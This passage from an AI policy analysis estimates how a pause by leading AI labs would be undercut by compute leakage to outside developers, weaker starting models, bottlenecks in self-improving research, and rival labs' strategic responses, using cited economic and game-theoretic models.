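The 37-month estimate includes no leakage in the strict sense, because these outsiders would have had a sixteenth of the leaders' research compute even without the pause. Suppose a tenth of the paused labs' research compute now reaches the outsiders as well. Their total rises from 0.0625 to 0.1625 of what the leaders had. The square root of that is 0.40, so they start at 40% of the leaders' speed instead of 25% and need 30 months instead of 37.

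Without the leak, the pause would have delayed the end of the period by 19 months, from month 18 to month 37. Leaking a tenth of the compute shortens that delay by seven months, or more than a third. At the start, the leakage rate is 10% measured by compute but 15% measured by speed.

This happens because the square-root curve is steepest at the bottom. Outsiders with few chips have good ideas they don't have the compute to test, so each extra chip helps them more than it helped the lab that gave it up. The effect shrinks as outsiders gain compute, and would disappear once they had a quarter of the leaders' research compute. At that point, a small leak would add about one percentage point of speed for each percentage point of compute, and beyond it the leak would add less.

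But pooling is a generous assumption. If ten groups split the sixteenth and shared nothing, each would start at 8% of the leaders' speed and need 55 months, 18 more than if they worked as one lab.

The effect would also depend on who got the leaked chips. One new company with the whole tenth and nothing else would need 33 months, less time than all the existing outsiders would need together without the leak. If the same chips were spread evenly over the ten separate groups, they would only reduce the groups' time from 55 months to 47. A government that could not stop every transfer would do better to stop the large ones.

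### The starting lag and the leaders' return

Outsiders would begin with weaker models, so they would have further to go. Under Gan's equation, outsiders who start six months behind and get no more help from the leaders would reach the leaders' stopping point after 13 months. They would finish the whole period after 39 months, only two months later than if they had started level, because their research capacity would have grown more than eightfold by then. If their compute never grew, the six-month lag would delay them by 20 months.

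The unpaused labs would get some help from the leaders' existing models and methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, adds a second source of progress for a follower, a share of the remaining gap that closes each month as knowledge spreads. Gan fits the equation to two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of about a year. The fit implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured the leader's contribution, and the estimate is sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, a lag of four months implies 94% and a lag of eight implies 58%.

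Under the same fit, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed when their models are equally good, about half the speed that a sixteenth of the compute would give. A follower this slow would catch the halted leader after 12 months and then need another 36 months on its own, for a total of 48 months.

Whether outsiders take 39 months or 48 could decide who finishes first if the leaders resume. Gan assumes that the paused labs' compute keeps growing, so after a three-year pause they would have 64 times as much as when they stopped. Work that would have taken them 18 months would then take 3.6, and they would finish in month 39.6. Outsiders who take 48 months would finish more than eight months after them, while those who take 39 would roughly tie.

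After a one-year pause, the leaders would need about 11 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project worries about the same thing under an international agreement, where compute that nobody uses for capabilities becomes "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. A government could limit this by letting research resume in steps. The paused labs might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for research, which would slow their return and give the outsiders more time.

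All of these calculations start at a milestone that the AI Futures Project's members expect between 2027 and 2030, according to their median forecasts. An earlier pause would leave everyone with more work to do. If the leaders had not paused, they would have finished 30 months after a pause date set one year before AI took over the coding. Outsiders six months behind the leaders would need about 53 months from that date.

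### Experiments or more agents

In Gan's equation, better models keep making research faster even if the number of experiments stays the same. Critics doubt this. An AI agent may propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone still has to test them. If testing is a hard bottleneck, a more capable agent soon stops speeding up research because it has to wait for results.

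Economists describe this as a question of how far one input can replace another. Suppose an outside lab rents four times as many research agents and runs the same number of experiments. If each agent needs a fixed number of experiments, the lab's research effort does not rise. If agents and experiments have equal weight, the effort doubles when they can partly replace each other and rises to two and a half times its original level when they are perfect substitutes.

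Under a full stop, outsiders could rent plenty of agents but no additional chips for experiments, so their progress would depend heavily on whether agents can replace some experiments by choosing the rest better. If they can, the full stop would give outsiders much of what they need for research.

There is little good evidence on how readily AI companies replace labour with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to estimate this from changes in prices, which was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, concluded that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say the obvious experiment would randomly vary the amounts of labour and compute given to research teams inside a lab, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress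 they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

OpenAI's use of compute suggests that agents are useful in its research. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI has far more chips for experiments than any outsider, so its agents are less likely to have to wait for results.

Holding φ at its starting value in Gan's equation represents a complete bottleneck, in which better models no longer speed up research. The leaders would then need 30 months instead of 18. Outsiders with a sixteenth of the compute would need 52 months instead of 37 if their compute doubled every six months, and 27 years instead of about ten if it never grew. So outsiders with growing compute would make considerable progress even without the loop, which matters most when compute is fixed.

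Outsiders also need more agents because theirs are weaker. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index is worth 15 to 30% more inference compute, in logarithmic terms. Open models trailed closed ones by eight points in the spring, and at that gap they would need 3 to 11 times as much inference to do the same research. The estimates behind this range date from 2023, and for some tasks no number of weaker agents would be enough.

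Training compute may be another bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year in the largest runs but only 1.5 times in small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, the maximum efficiency is proportional to training compute, and a model's ability depends on efficiency multiplied by compute. However good its algorithms became, an outsider with a sixteenth of the leaders' training compute would then be limited to 1/256 of the leaders' maximum for that product.

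Cunningham and colleagues also raise a more hopeful possibility for outsiders. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were building ever larger data centres and had little reason to look for others. A small lab has good reason to look for methods that work with less compute. Epoch AI notes that labs short of compute can take risks on unusual methods that might save a lot of it, while a leader with an enormous training run tends to use proven recipes. A small lab might therefore do better than the square root suggests, but the largest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, so the record gives little reason to count on it.

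### Whether the loop can feed itself

Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If better models more than make up for this, progress speeds up even with fixed compute and staff. Otherwise, it slows unless somebody keeps adding chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration and test for it by multiplying three numbers.

The loop feeds itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the capability gained from greater efficiency, about 6.5 index points each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. The third is the proportion by which each additional index point raises research effort. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more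 than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

Their rough estimate for recent years is a 9% gain per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of about four. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a factor of about nine.

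Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated the gain, and people's work is only one input to research. But the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones, because models have only recently become good enough to run long tasks. The paper therefore does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. Each gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. The loop would more than double what additional chips and people achieve, but it would fade without them.

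Older evidence also supports this. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, including a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson for the research group Forethought. In those studies, earlier discoveries did not make later ones easier fast enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The studies leave open whether AI now helps with research enough to change that result.

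This test doesn't depend on a developer's size. A small outside sector would start slowly, but if its models raised research effort by the same percentage per point, its progress would accelerate or fade just as the leaders' would. In an example with invented numbers, the leaders begin by tripling the efficiency of their algorithms each year, and the outsiders begin at a quarter of that growth rate, about 32% a year. Each group's growth rate then doubles after every tenfold gain in efficiency if returns are high, or halves if they are low.

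| Returns to research | Outsiders' compute | Years for the first tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fixed | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Low | Fixed | 12.1 | 24.2 | 48.4 |
| High | Doubles every 6 months | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low | Doubles every 6 months | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If returns are high, outsiders still accelerate, though later, even on fixed compute. If returns are low, they nearly stop unless their compute grows, and their progress then depends on how fast they can get chips. A government that believed returns were low could therefore rely heavily on restricting chips. If returns were high, the same restriction would only delay the outsiders.

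Gan's equation assumes high returns, since speed rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. Outsiders with a sixteenth of the compute and no growth finish in as little as 127 months only because of this assumption. The outsiders would take much longer if Cunningham and colleagues' present estimate continued to hold.

Outsiders might also pass the threshold without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts epidemiology's reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case of a disease causes. The version for AI research compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. A developer can cross that line while its progress still looks slow, or progress fast without crossing it. Officials who watched only the outsiders' benchmark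 scores could therefore react too late.

The acceleration might also be narrow, because agents do best when a computer can score their work. Cunningham and colleagues show why this can produce only a short spurt. If half of a training run's cost comes from steps that agents can improve and half from steps they can't, even cutting the first half to zero would only double overall efficiency. Outsiders with experienced researchers could have them work on the other half.

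There is also a slower financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Early in a pause, this would favour the leading labs, because they would still be selling the best models. Once an outsider's model passed theirs, customers would have a reason to switch, and the outsider's compute might then grow faster.

### How rivals respond to restraint

These estimates assume that the outsiders devote a fixed share of their compute to research, but they might change that share. Gan studies this with a model of three equal labs that compete for a commercial prize and all lose everything if any of them causes a catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to research. He sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, and adjusts the strength of the competition until all three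 labs choose a 50% share.

If one lab then cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two each reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. With one competitor nearly out of the race, each remaining lab has better odds of winning and gains less from hurrying. The first lab gives up 50 points of research share and the others give up 30 between them, so the leakage rate is about −60%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if a common rule bound all three labs to the same low share, so the single lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction possible under such a rule.

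The negative rate is fragile. It depends on the prize being large relative to what each lab is worth without it, and for small changes Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up. His model also doesn't allow chips or staff to move between labs, so it leaves out the most obvious kinds of leakage.

Pausing all the leading labs would instead leave many outsiders competing for the prize. In Gan's baseline, when the number of labs rises from three to four, each lab raises its research share from 50% to the maximum of 95%, because it has another rival to beat and takes responsibility for less of the shared danger. If the outsiders did the same, pooled research with a sixteenth of the total compute would take 32 months instead of 37. But this effect, too, depends on how the danger grows with the number of labs, and small companies short of revenue could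 hardly stop serving customers.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. Gan finds that labs would then choose to use only 0.06% of their compute for research, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18.

Outsiders in a pause would probably not behave this way, because universities publish to gain credit, not to win the prize in Gan's model, and would keep doing research. Publication would also keep separate groups from repeating one another's work, which could bring their 55 months down towards 37. Gan's calculation leaves out this gain because it counts the labs' average research effort, not their total. He acknowledges that real publication is delayed, that labs would keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals would read the rest.

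The probabilities in Gan's model are less reliable than the direction of the effects. Gan also tries a 25% chance of catastrophe, but his model can't reproduce labs choosing to spend half their compute on research if that chance is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates cover more than a full-speed race. In his model, labs choose what share of their compute to spend on research and never change it, and their compute grows whatever happens.

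When a foreign follower is racing the leader, a rule's form matters as much as its strictness. Gan puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 29%, and a compute floor that leaves 5% for capability research and 25% for safety reduces it to 41%. But a monthly cap on risk raises it to 97%, and a minimum age for the models that labs use in research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. This ranking rests on the large assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes.

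A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead while doing very little research. In Gan's calibration, using 0.86% of its compute for research is enough to keep the follower from overtaking. If outsiders had a sixteenth of the leaders' compute and used half of it for research, the leaders would need to use a little over 3% of theirs to match them. The AI Futures Project's compute floors leave the leaders 5% for research, so the outsiders would keep getting closer but, on these assumptions, would not overtake them.
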